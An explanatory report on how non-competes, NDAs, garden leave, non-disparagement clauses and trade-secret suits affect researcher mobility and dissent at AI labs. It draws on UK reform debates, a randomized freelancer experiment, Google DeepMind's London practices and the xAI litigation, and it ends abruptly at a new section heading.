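# How employee mobility rules shape safety knowledge and dissent at AI labs

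## The contracts that bind AI lab staff and where they hold

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other technology firms, they use employment contracts that can limit what people do after they leave, including where they work, what they disclose and whether they criticise the company. Courts enforce some of these terms but not others, and which ones they enforce varies by state and country. Two researchers with nearly the same contract at the same lab may therefore face different restrictions if they work in different places.

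These contracts matter for AI safety because a lab's staff have much of its knowledge about making models safe and are best placed to notice when something is going wrong. Economists have spent years measuring the effects of such contracts in other industries but have measured very little at AI labs, so most conclusions about labs are inferred from those industries.

### From the offer letter to the exit papers

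A researcher who joins an AI lab may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal information the employer treats as confidential. This could include training methods, unreleased results and internal test reports. The promise usually outlasts the job, either for a fixed number of years or for as long as the information stays secret. If she breaks it, the lab can seek an injunction (a court order to stop) and sue for damages. The lab would have some of those rights even without an NDA, because the law separately protects trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a firm keeps secret.

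The same packet will probably include an invention assignment, which gives the employer ownership of what she invents in the course of the job. She can still leave, but a method she worked out at the lab stays the lab's property, and the lab can sue for ownership if she patents it elsewhere. The assignment normally covers the period of employment, though some employers extend it for several months afterward. In California, section 2870 of the Labor Code prevents an employer from claiming an invention that a worker made entirely on her own time, without the firm's equipment or secrets. This protection doesn't apply if the invention relates to the firm's business or research, as an AI researcher's AI side project likely would.

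A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) puts the typical length at around six months and notes clauses of up to 24 months. The former employer does not have to pay the worker during this period unless the contract or local law requires it. To enforce the clause, a lab asks a court to forbid the new job, and it may also threaten to sue the new employer.

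A non-solicitation clause is narrower than a non-compete. It lets a departing employee join a rival but forbids her to recruit her old colleagues or approach the old firm's customers, commonly for six months to a year. In AI the ban on recruiting probably matters more, since a research group is worth more to a rival than any one of its members. Some British contracts add a non-dealing clause, which bars business with former clients even when the client makes the first approach. The employer can again seek an injunction and damages, though it can be hard to prove who approached whom.

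If she now resigns and her contract has a long notice period, the lab can put her on garden leave, which means it keeps paying her but she may not work for anyone else. She is still an employee, so starting at a rival would breach her contract, and the lab can ask a court to hold her to the remaining weeks or months. Google DeepMind has used garden leave with staff in the UK. Garden leave differs from a non-compete in that the employer pays for every month of absence.

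A lab may also ask a departing employee to sign an exit agreement, which sets the terms of departure. Typically, the employee gives up legal claims against the company in return for severance pay or something else of value. The employer's leverage depends on what it can withhold. Much of the pay at technology firms is equity that vests (becomes the worker's own) over several years, and employees who leave normally lose whatever has not vested. Vested equity, the shares or share-like units they have already earned, should be safe, but OpenAI's exit papers put it at risk until the company dropped the term in 2024.

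Exit agreements also often include a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the employer, even with true statements or public information. The clause often has no end date, and if a former employee breaks it, the company can sue or, where the agreement allows, reclaim the severance. An NDA can have much the same effect if it defines confidential information broadly enough. Here, "silence clause" means any NDA or non-disparagement clause broad enough to cover concerns about the employer's conduct. Whistleblower statutes override silence clauses for certain reports to certain recipients, called protected disclosures.

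### The same clause in San Francisco and Seattle

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. Under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, a contract is void to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the state has treated such clauses as void wherever the worker signed them, and workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce one. California courts have struck down many non-solicitation clauses for the same reason.

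Under California's rule, a lab in San Francisco cannot stop a researcher from leaving to join a rival. It can still enforce her NDA and invention assignment, sue over trade secrets, and vest her equity over enough years to make leaving expensive.

Elsewhere in the United States, the law varies by state. In *Ban Noncompete Agreements Nationwide*, a brief for the think tank American Compass, Griswold (2026) counted four states that ban non-competes outright: California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma. Nine more and the District of Columbia void them for workers who earn less than a set threshold, and 25 have other statutory limits, such as bans for particular industries. The remaining twelve leave the matter to judges, who apply a reasonableness test that dates back to the English case *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711). They ask whether the restraint goes further than the employer's legitimate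 interests require, and weigh those interests against the hardship to the worker and any injury to the public.

Income thresholds do little to protect AI researchers. Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, set its threshold for employees at $123,394.17 a year, according to 2025 figures that the Department for Business and Trade collected. A senior researcher at a leading lab earns far more than that. Legislators set these thresholds to protect people who cannot afford a lawyer or a period without work.

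In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single rule. The rule classed non-competes as an unfair method of competition and would have forbidden employers to impose or enforce them, with exceptions for the sale of a business and for existing agreements with senior executives. The FTC forecast 8,500 more new businesses a year and a 20 to 34% rise in patents, figures that the UK's Department for Business and Trade repeats in its own case for reform. These forecasts were never tested, because a federal district court in Texas set the rule aside nationwide in August 2024, before it took effect. The court held in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* that the FTC lacked the power to make the rule.

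The FTC appealed, but in September 2025, under a new administration, it withdrew its appeals and accepted the ruling. According to Griswold, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson holds that antitrust law still forbids unreasonable non-competes, and has brought cases against individual employers. One was Gateway Services, a pet cremation business whose non-competes covered the drivers who transported the remains. Employers may learn from a steady run of such cases which non-competes are unlawful. But this seems unlikely to help a well-paid researcher who knows real secrets, because hers is the case where an employer can best argue that the restraint is reasonable. Griswold wants Congress to pass the Workforce Mobility Act, a bipartisan bill that would ban nearly all non-competes nationwide.

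### What the UK has promised

The non-compete of the researcher in the London office is in restraint of trade, so it is unenforceable unless her employer shows that it is reasonable. A court would accept a non-compete of more than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances. The employer could much more easily justify six months for someone who knows a lab's unreleased work.

British governments have been reviewing non-compete clauses for years, a history the law firm Blake Morgan traces in *Non compete clauses in employment contracts under review*. An early review found restrictive covenants useful to employers and left them unchanged. A consultation in December 2020 proposed requiring employers to pay workers for the length of the restriction, as France, Germany and Italy already do. In May 2023 ministers chose a three-month cap on the clauses instead, but they did not legislate before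 the July 2024 election.

The working paper of November 2025 reopened the question with four main options: a cap on the length of non-compete clauses, perhaps shorter for large companies than for small ones; an outright ban; a ban below a salary threshold; and a ban below a threshold combined with a three-month cap for everyone above it. The choice matters greatly for AI staff, because a threshold alone would leave most of them under the current rules. The Department for Business and Trade presented the combined option as a way to reach higher-paid sectors, and said it hears that non-competes hold back competition in tech and AI. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, also made a case for reform in its response to the paper.

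Pressure then came from AI start-ups. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a company founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Сизов (2026) reported in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, on a Ukrainian technology site, that twenty founders signed it. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in Manchester that the government would legislate. Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, quotes a transcript in which Burnham promised that non-competes "will no longer be a barrier to hiring for our most promising startups" and growing firms. Read literally, that covers a researcher who leaves a large lab for a start-up, but not one who moves to another large lab. Burnham also promised to protect workers in everyday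 jobs and to bring forward options on restrictive practices more widely, but did not specify the law's scope or give a timetable.

Crane (2026) wrote that day in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, that the government intended to do something but it was not yet clear what. Financial lobby groups asked for non-competes to be adjusted rather than abolished. The Budget in late October gave employers little more detail, according to the experts in Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. As of late 2026, the UK government has firmly promised legislation, but the old reasonableness test still applies.

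A ban might also change less than its supporters hope. Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that City firms would make more use of garden leave instead. The researcher would be better off, since she would draw a salary while she waited, but a start-up that wanted her in January would still have to wait until the summer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will also look at long notice periods, and that part of the reform may matter more for labs than the ban.

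### Signing, enforceability and belief

Non-competes are common even among workers who aren't executives. The Department for Business and Trade uses an estimate that around 5 million employees in Great Britain have one. It also cites London School of Economics research that found them among 26% of UK workers. The two figures come from different research and are hard to reconcile, since 26% of British employees would be more than 7 million. Higher earners are more likely to have a non-compete. The CMA found them among 20 to 30% of workers earning less than £99,000 and more than 40% of those earning £100,000 or above.

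American estimates are even less precise. Griswold puts the share of workers with a non-compete between one in five and one in two, and reports that almost two in five have signed one at some point. Part of the spread probably comes from whom the researchers asked, since workers who haven't read their contracts fully can't report a clause they missed. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed workers and found a rate of 18% overall and about a third in professional, scientific and technical occupations. Alexander Colvin and Heidi Shierholz used a survey of employers, half of which imposed a non-compete on at least one employee and almost a third on all of them. None of these surveys covers AI labs separately, so the closest guide is the higher rate among technical and well-paid staff, though even that is only a rough guide for labs in California.

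The economists Dan Andrews and Andrea Garnero gathered evidence from across rich countries in an OECD paper, *Five facts on non-compete and related clauses in OECD countries* (2025). In the summary quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, they judge the clauses more common than most people would have thought, and perhaps on the rise. They add that employers usually combine a non-compete with an NDA, which makes it hard for researchers to separate the effects of the two. Employers also appear to include non-competes in contracts even where no court would uphold them, simply to deter people from leaving.

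That last practice works only because signing a clause, being bound by it and believing oneself bound are different things. A worker can sign a non-compete in a state where it is void and obey it anyway. In a YouGov survey cited by the Department for Business and Trade, about half of respondents thought their employer likely or very likely to enforce the clause. Few of those who knew about it beforehand had negotiated. Caution is also fairly rational in Britain, where the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so even a worker with a strong case takes a risk by going to court. Signing a clause and believing oneself bound by it are easily confused. The department itself describes the CMA's 20 to 30% in one place as the share of lower-paid workers who believe a non-compete covers them, and in another as the share of contracts that contain one.

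A change in the law immediately changes whether a clause can be enforced, but signed contracts stay as they were, and workers' beliefs about them may take years to change. A study of a legal change may therefore miss much of the clauses' effect. AI researchers can afford lawyers and talk to one another, so they may know their rights better than most workers, though this is a guess.

### What a researcher takes along

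Some of what a lab employee knows is written down, including code, test procedures and the rules for when a model may be released. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. She may sense when a test result looks too good to be true, or remember which fixes the team tried and why they failed. Without this knowledge, a rival could read all of a lab's evaluation manual and still run the evaluation badly.

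NDAs and trade secret law protect written material better than tacit knowledge. A copied file leaves a trace and a court can order its return, but a court cannot order an employee to forget how to do her job. To keep tacit knowledge from a competitor, an employer has to keep the employee from working there. A non-compete or garden leave can do this for a few months, which in this field can be long enough for the knowledge to become outdated.

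When an employee moves, her new employer gains from knowledge that the old one paid to produce. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, and it is the main argument for letting people change jobs freely. Employers answer that if anyone can leave with the firm's knowledge, firms will share less of it internally and train fewer people. Conversable Economist sets out this concern but mostly favors free movement. The Department for Business and Trade also notes that employers might respond to a ban on non-compete clauses by restricting information sharing within the firm. At an AI lab, this could leave fewer people who know enough about a model to have concerns about it.

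The contracts raise three questions about AI labs: whether they slow the spread of safety practices (the methods a lab uses to find, prevent or respond to harm from its models), whether they keep insiders from raising concerns, and whether they help to gather talent in a few firms. The answers can differ. California's ban on non-competes lets a researcher take her skill at testing models to a rival within days, but she may still be bound by a promise never to criticise the lab she left. The same freedom to move could also let the richest lab hire most of the people who know how to do such tests.

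## How non-competes and garden leave change who moves

In several surveys, workers who have signed a non-compete earn more than those who haven't, but this may be because firms bind the people they value most. Isolating the effect of the clause itself requires assigning non-competes at random. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) did this with about 14,000 job offers in *Clause and Effect*. Their recruits were freelancers doing an hour of work for an investment firm, which is very different from AI research, but no other study measures so directly how a non-compete affects the person who signs it.

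### An hour of work and a six-month ban

The experiment ran in the summer and autumn of 2023 with two wealth management firms, Firm A and Firm B. Firm A offered 13,851 freelance recruiters a job reading eight résumés for a real vacancy and giving feedback. It paid for at most one hour, but the contract stayed open afterwards. About a quarter of the recruiters who did the task asked about the next one or said they were ready for it.

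The researchers randomly varied the recruiters' pay, either $25 or $60 an hour, and their non-compete. Some recruiters got a contract without a non-compete. Others got one hidden on page seven of eight, where Firm A used to put it. A third group got a prominent clause, which Firm A announced in its first message and printed on page one, with a separate signature. The clause barred recruiters for six months from any competing business in the United States, including those in finance, technology, healthcare and publishing. Every contract also contained an NDA. Firm A had promised the researchers that it would never enforce either restriction.

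The prominent clause cut the share who finished the task by 15%, about as much as lowering the pay by $12 an hour would have. Women were less likely to take the job when they saw the clause, while men showed no aversion to it. Recruiters who normally charged high rates were more reluctant than those who charged less.

The hidden clause had no detectable effect on how many people finished the task, apparently because few of them read it. Although recruiters deal with employment terms for a living, half of those who opened that contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on page seven, where the clause appeared. The clause seems to have deterred the few who did read it. Among people who spent at least five seconds on page seven, those who found a non-compete there were about ten percentage points less likely to sign.

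In this experiment, the higher wage attracted more people, but it attracted no more of them to contracts with a non-compete than to contracts without one, and only about 1% of recruiters tried to bargain. Defenders of non-competes often argue that workers agree to them in exchange for better pay. The experiment tests only the workers' side of that argument, because Firm A could not adjust its wages to make up for the clause as an ordinary employer might.

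### What a worker weighs before signing

Cowgill and colleagues explain these choices with a small model. A worker accepts the job if

w + d − p̂n · p̂e · k ≥ 0

Here w is the wage, and d is her taste for the job, which is negative because she would rather not do it for free. k is her loss if a non-compete later blocks a better job. p̂n is the probability she assigns to the contract containing a non-compete, and p̂e is the probability she assigns to the firm being able to enforce it.

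Suppose a job pays a worker $60, she dislikes it enough that she wouldn't do it for less than $40, and a blocked move would cost her $100. She hasn't read the contract, but she guesses there is a 20% chance that it has a non-compete and a 50% chance that a non-compete would be enforced. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 = $10. She signs because she expects to come out $60 − $40 − $10 = $10 ahead. If she had seen the clause, p̂n (her estimate of the chance of a non-compete) would have been 1 and the expected cost $50. She would then have expected to lose $30 and turned the job down.

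A colleague with the same tastes sees the clause but thinks the chance of enforcement is only 10%. His expected cost is again $10, so he signs. A prominent clause therefore both informs people and selects for those who doubt it will be enforced.

If the firm blocks her move, the woman who signed without reading ends up at 60 − 40 − 100 = −$80, so she is worse off than if she had stayed at home, even though she agreed freely. The firm has little reason to warn her. It gains from including a clause workers can't see if the clause benefits it at all, whereas a clause they can see must be worth more to the firm than workers expect it to cost them, which is $50 in this example.

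### When the reminder arrived

About four weeks after the recruiters finished, Firm B wrote to ask for their help finding candidates for a similar vacancy. It offered them either $27 or $62 an hour, again at random. A recruiter could do the job easily by passing on the résumés from Firm A, but doing so would break the NDA.

At first, around two thirds of the recruiters took Firm B's offer, whether or not they had signed a non-compete. Four weeks later, Firm A reminded everyone of their obligations. It told recruiters with a non-compete that the agreement barred them from working for competitors, and added, "We will monitor your compliance with these requirements". It reminded the others only about confidentiality. Two days later, Firm B told all of them that it was still interested.

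| Share of recruiters who | No non-compete | Prominent clause | Hidden clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| had a contract with Firm B before the reminder | about 64% | 69% | 66% |
| had a contract with Firm B after the reminder | about 39% | 27% | 17% |
| passed on Firm A's résumés before the reminder | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| passed on Firm A's résumés after the reminder | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The percentages in the table cover recruiters who had worked for Firm A. The paper's headline figures count everyone Firm A invited, including the large majority who never took the job. Of every 1,000 recruiters invited without a non-compete, about 50 had a contract with Firm B after the reminder. The number was about 32 with the prominent clause, or 36% lower, and about 24 with the hidden clause, or 52% lower.

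Cowgill and colleagues write in their abstract that removing a non-compete increases mobility by 36 to 52%, but the results in the body of the paper support these figures as the falls in mobility when a non-compete is added, from 50 to 32 and from 50 to 24. Removing the clause therefore has a larger effect than the abstract suggests, with rises of about 56% and 108%.

The hidden clause held people back more than the prominent one. In the model, this is because many of the recruiters who signed a clause on page one doubted that anyone would enforce it, so a reminder was less likely to change their minds. A smaller comparison suggests that the reminder caused the effect. Among 314 recruiters who had skipped page seven, those with a non-compete did not know they had signed one. Before the reminder, the clause made no detectable difference to whether they worked for Firm B. Afterwards, those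 who had just learned of it were about 12 percentage points less likely to do so, from a base of 38%.

Across everyone invited, the hidden clause reduced total earnings from the two firms by 12% and the prominent clause by 17%. (The abstract again gives these as increases from removing the clause, but here the percentages differ only slightly.) Recruiters who saw the clause lost money mostly by declining Firm A's job, while those who didn't see it lost money by later refusing Firm B's. Records from the freelance platform showed no sign that the recruiters made up the difference with other clients there.

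In the last phase, Firm A released people from their non-competes about three months early, while a new job advertisement went out to them, both in random order. Among recruiters who had seen the advertisement, 25% of those still bound applied, compared with 34% of those already released and about 42% of those who had never had a non-compete. Release therefore closed roughly half the gap. So non-competes only delay some applications, but people don't necessarily apply as soon as they are free to.

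### Almost nobody passed on the résumés

Courts enforce non-competes largely because employers say they need them to protect secrets. Cowgill and colleagues could test this directly because they had made small changes to the text of Firm A's résumés and could recognise any that turned up at Firm B. About 4% of the recruiters who had worked for Firm A passed one to Firm B, and the non-compete made no detectable difference. Specialists who forecast the results had expected leaks from 38% of recruiters without a non-compete and 27% of those with the prominent clause.

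The paper concludes that an NDA alone can protect secrets and that the data rule out even small effects of adding a non-compete. That is fair in percentage points, but so few people leaked that a small change in percentage points could be a large change in proportion. Judging by the reported margins of error, the prominent clause might have cut leaks before the reminder by as much as half. The experiment gives firmer evidence that most people bound only by an NDA kept the secret when they had an easy, paid opportunity to give it away.

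### Why a void clause still works

The recruiters lived all over the United States, including in states whose courts refuse to enforce non-competes. After the reminder, the clause reduced moves to Firm B about as much in those states as elsewhere.

This is what one would expect in the model, because the worker's decision depends on p̂e, her belief about the chance of enforcement, and not on the true chance. If she lives in California and thinks a void clause has a 50% chance of holding, it affects her decision exactly as a valid clause with the same perceived chance would. J.J. Prescott and Evan Starr found in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024) that workers generally do not know that California's courts won't enforce a non-compete. An employer can take advantage of this just by emailing a departing worker about her obligations.

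Firm A's contract named Florida law and a Florida court, and Florida enforces non-competes, so a careful Californian might have doubted which state's rules would apply. But hardly anyone read the contract closely enough to notice this, so a general fear of breaking a signed agreement seems the more likely explanation.

### When the law itself changes

Studies of legal changes miss the workers who would obey a void clause anyway, but they still find clear effects. In 1985 Michigan repealed a set of old antitrust statutes that included its ban on non-competes. The ban was apparently repealed by accident, but employers could suddenly enforce clauses that had been void. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, uses this change to study inventors through patent records, which show where an inventor worked at the time of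 each patent. It uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in Michigan with the change in other states that didn't enforce non-competes.

Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for those whose skills were specific to their firm and for specialists in narrow technical fields. A specialist has few possible employers, and nearly all compete with her current one, so a ban on joining competitors covers most of the jobs she could do. Moves by inventors who didn't patent again don't appear in patent records, so the study's count is incomplete. Still, the inventors resemble AI researchers much more than freelance recruiters do.

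Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduces both job mobility and earnings across the wider workforce, with larger effects among the workers most likely to sign them. Part of the reason is that workers who can't credibly threaten to leave can't use a labour shortage to get a raise. Stricter enforcement in one state also harmed workers across the border in neighbouring states. Neither study measured the effect on AI researchers, but if the same mechanism operates in AI, where labs bid against each other for a small number of people, a binding non-compete could cost a researcher an unusually large raise.

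### Google DeepMind in London

The best-known non-competes in AI are those of Google DeepMind, whose London staff work under English law. Business Insider reported on them in April 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), the non-competes apply especially to people on key projects such as Gemini, and bar staff from joining rivals like OpenAI or Microsoft for months. Some senior researchers had to spend a full year on paid garden leave. Fortune (2025) put the range at six to twelve months. Google has not published how many people the restrictions cover.

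The reports use "non-compete" and "garden leave" almost interchangeably, but DeepMind reportedly pays its staff while they wait. Staff complained about the delay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who was by then a vice president at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He advised people not to sign such contracts, though as an executive at a rival, he stood to gain if they didn't. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

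There is no public sign that these terms have changed. Google has recently rewritten its contracts for new hires, but the change that Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes removed a ban on criticising the company after leaving, not limits on working for competitors. Former DeepMind staff were still campaigning against non-competes and garden leave in September 2026, so the practice has probably continued.

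DeepMind's contract restrictions have not stopped people from leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all direct competitors. The leavers included prominent people in London, where the restrictions apply. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues from the same project followed (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google has also offered some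 staff large retention bonuses, which suggests that the contracts alone are not enough to keep them.

These figures show that non-competes don't stop all of DeepMind's researchers from going to its rivals, but they can't show that the non-competes are ineffective. The figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including those in California, where non-competes are void. The ratio also falls when a company hires fewer people, even if no more people leave. And without the restrictions, DeepMind might have lost more people in London.

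### How far recruiters can stand in for researchers

The experiment's finding about inattention may apply to AI labs too, even though the stakes there are much higher. The recruiters earned an average of about $54 from both firms together, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, while a researcher choosing between offers worth a fortune has good reason to read the contract carefully. But when a DeepMind engineer publicly defied her contract's ban on criticism in October 2026, other British employees checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital. Some of them, it seems, hadn't known or had forgotten what they had signed. DeepMind's non-competes have had far more publicity since 2025, so ignorance of those is probably rarer now.

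The reminder's effect seems more likely to carry over. Firm A was a small investment company that threatened nothing specific, yet one message from it drove many recruiters away from paid work. Google could afford to sue, and a researcher in London who lost would probably have to pay Google's legal costs too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a Google employee who said the ban on criticism was there to intimidate, even "if it's not enforceable". Cowgill and colleagues think real lawsuits would deter workers more than their experiment did, and would stop some competitors from making offers at all.

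On the other hand, AI researchers have much more to gain by moving. To offset the clause after the reminder, Firm B would have had to raise its pay by about $29 an hour for recruiters who had signed the prominent version and by about $50, more than its average offer, for those who had signed the hidden one. Freelancers are rarely offered double their rate, but a leading lab that wants a particular researcher can offer far more than her current salary and can wait for her. For such people a non-compete probably works mainly as a delay. It may be a bigger obstacle for a junior researcher, or for one who wants to join a small start-up that can't hold a position open for a year.

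The result on secrets transfers least well to AI labs. A recruiter can work for Firm B without opening the résumé files from Firm A, but a researcher can't set her tacit knowledge aside in the same way. Cowgill and colleagues caution that their finding applies best to things like client lists. An NDA may therefore protect a lab's documents about as well as it protected Firm A's résumés, and the lab may still have a reason to want a non-compete. But a non-compete that keeps a researcher's tacit knowledge from a competitor withholds all of it, including what she knows about testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

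Google could provide a better and much more direct test of these clauses than any freelance platform, because it employs similar researchers in London, where it can impose them, and in California, where it can't. The test would compare how long leavers from each office take to start work at a rival, and how many never do. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

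## Trade-secret lawsuits where non-competes are void

A California lab can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, but if she takes trade secrets with her, it can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and a similar California statute. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to these suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property law gives AI little protection.

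### What the lab has to prove

Under the federal act, almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Unreleased training code easily meets both conditions, and an unpublished test for dangerous behaviour might too if it would save a rival months of work. A record of failures can also qualify, because the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, extends protection to costly research showing that a process does not work.

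A researcher's general skill is not a trade secret, even if she acquired all of it at the lab. If she learned there how to design a good evaluation, she can design one for her next employer, but she can't hand over the lab's test questions or unreleased results. A lawyer could describe much of her tacit knowledge, such as her sense of which tests a model is likely to recognize as tests, as either general skill or a trade secret.

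Courts deal with this mostly by making the company specify what it claims to own. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that a growing number of federal courts want the secret identified with "sufficient particularity". A company that mixes its real secrets with things everyone in the field knows may have its case dismissed.

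Employment contracts are much less specific about what is confidential. In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes a standard agreement that covers ideas, techniques, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. xAI also told the court that trade secrets protect nearly all of its developments, including know-how. A researcher who took this language literally would struggle to do any AI work elsewhere.

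Once the lab has identified a secret, it must show that the defendant misappropriated it, either by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy, or by disclosing or using it without consent. Copying is fairly easy to prove, because downloads leave logs, but use is harder. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused former executives of copying its source code for a start-up called AllRide. WeRide had no direct view of AllRide's code, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after one of the executives left. The court accepted this as grounds for an injunction.

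The law firm Beck Reed Riden doubts that a plaintiff could trace a stolen file's influence on a language model without access to the rival's systems. An evaluation method would be even harder to trace, because a rival can run it internally and never publish the results. A lab's suit is therefore likely to begin with evidence that somebody copied files.

### Orders before trial

A trial can be years away, so the orders a court makes in the first weeks may matter more to a researcher than the verdict. A temporary restraining order usually lasts for days or weeks, and a preliminary injunction can last until the trial ends. To get either, the company generally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable injury, meaning harm that money can't repair. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Employees who sign xAI's agreement accept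 in advance that even a threatened violation would cause irreparable injury, and that xAI may seek an injunction without posting a bond.

Under the federal act, a court may not use these orders to stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

### Inevitable disclosure

In some states, an employer can go further and argue "inevitable disclosure", meaning that the new job is so similar to the old one that the worker can't do it without using the old employer's secrets, however honest she is. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order keeping a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for about five months. The argument fits AI research well, because someone who knows why her old lab abandoned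 a training method can hardly forget it when her new lab proposes the same one.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete the worker had never agreed to, and California does not permit non-competes. *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010) added that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation. According to Beck Reed Riden, federal courts applying California law have consistently followed the same principle.

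### xAI and the engineer who never started

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped to train Grok. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to his own storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. It says he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide the copying. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later. On his last day he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, and that Li then admitted it in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. It sued him on 28 August.

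Five days later, Judge Rita Lin modified and signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had to answer xAI's questions under oath and surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could search them. The order also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. Until then, he couldn't discuss generative AI with any employee or customer of a competitor, which, read literally, included anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

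While it lasted, the order restricted Li more than most non-competes would, and its length depended partly on xAI. But the court based it on evidence that he had copied files, not on what he knew. The order still covered far more than those files, because it used the contract's broad definition of confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the court would issue some restraining order, so the order is weak evidence of what a court would do over a defendant's objection.

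Li has a strong reason not to give his side. According to his court filings, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he learned he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison per count. His lawyers argued that answering xAI would help prosecutors build their case, and on 9 September Lin allowed him to invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question. OpenAI withdrew its offer and Li never started there. The order was preliminary and did not decide whether he had stolen anything.

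### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. It pointed to eight engineers and executives who had left for OpenAI around the same time. It accused Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code. It also alleged that an OpenAI recruiter who had messaged them on the encrypted app Signal was part of a scheme to obtain the code.

OpenAI answered in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that xAI had described what other people did before joining OpenAI and nothing that OpenAI did. It said that the link its recruiter sent Li led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that by xAI's own account Fraiture had deleted his copies before he started. Its lawyers wrote that "mere access is not misuse" in response to the claims about others who had only seen confidential material at xAI.

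Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She found that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Beck Reed Riden points out that the restraining order against Li had made this case harder to win. Because Li never worked at OpenAI, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that OpenAI had used his files.

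xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused in March, on the ground that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the amended complaint too. Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she held, in the account of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI can't refile the same claims and could revive them only on appeal. Its claims against Li are a separate case, which this ruling did not settle.

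### Apple against OpenAI

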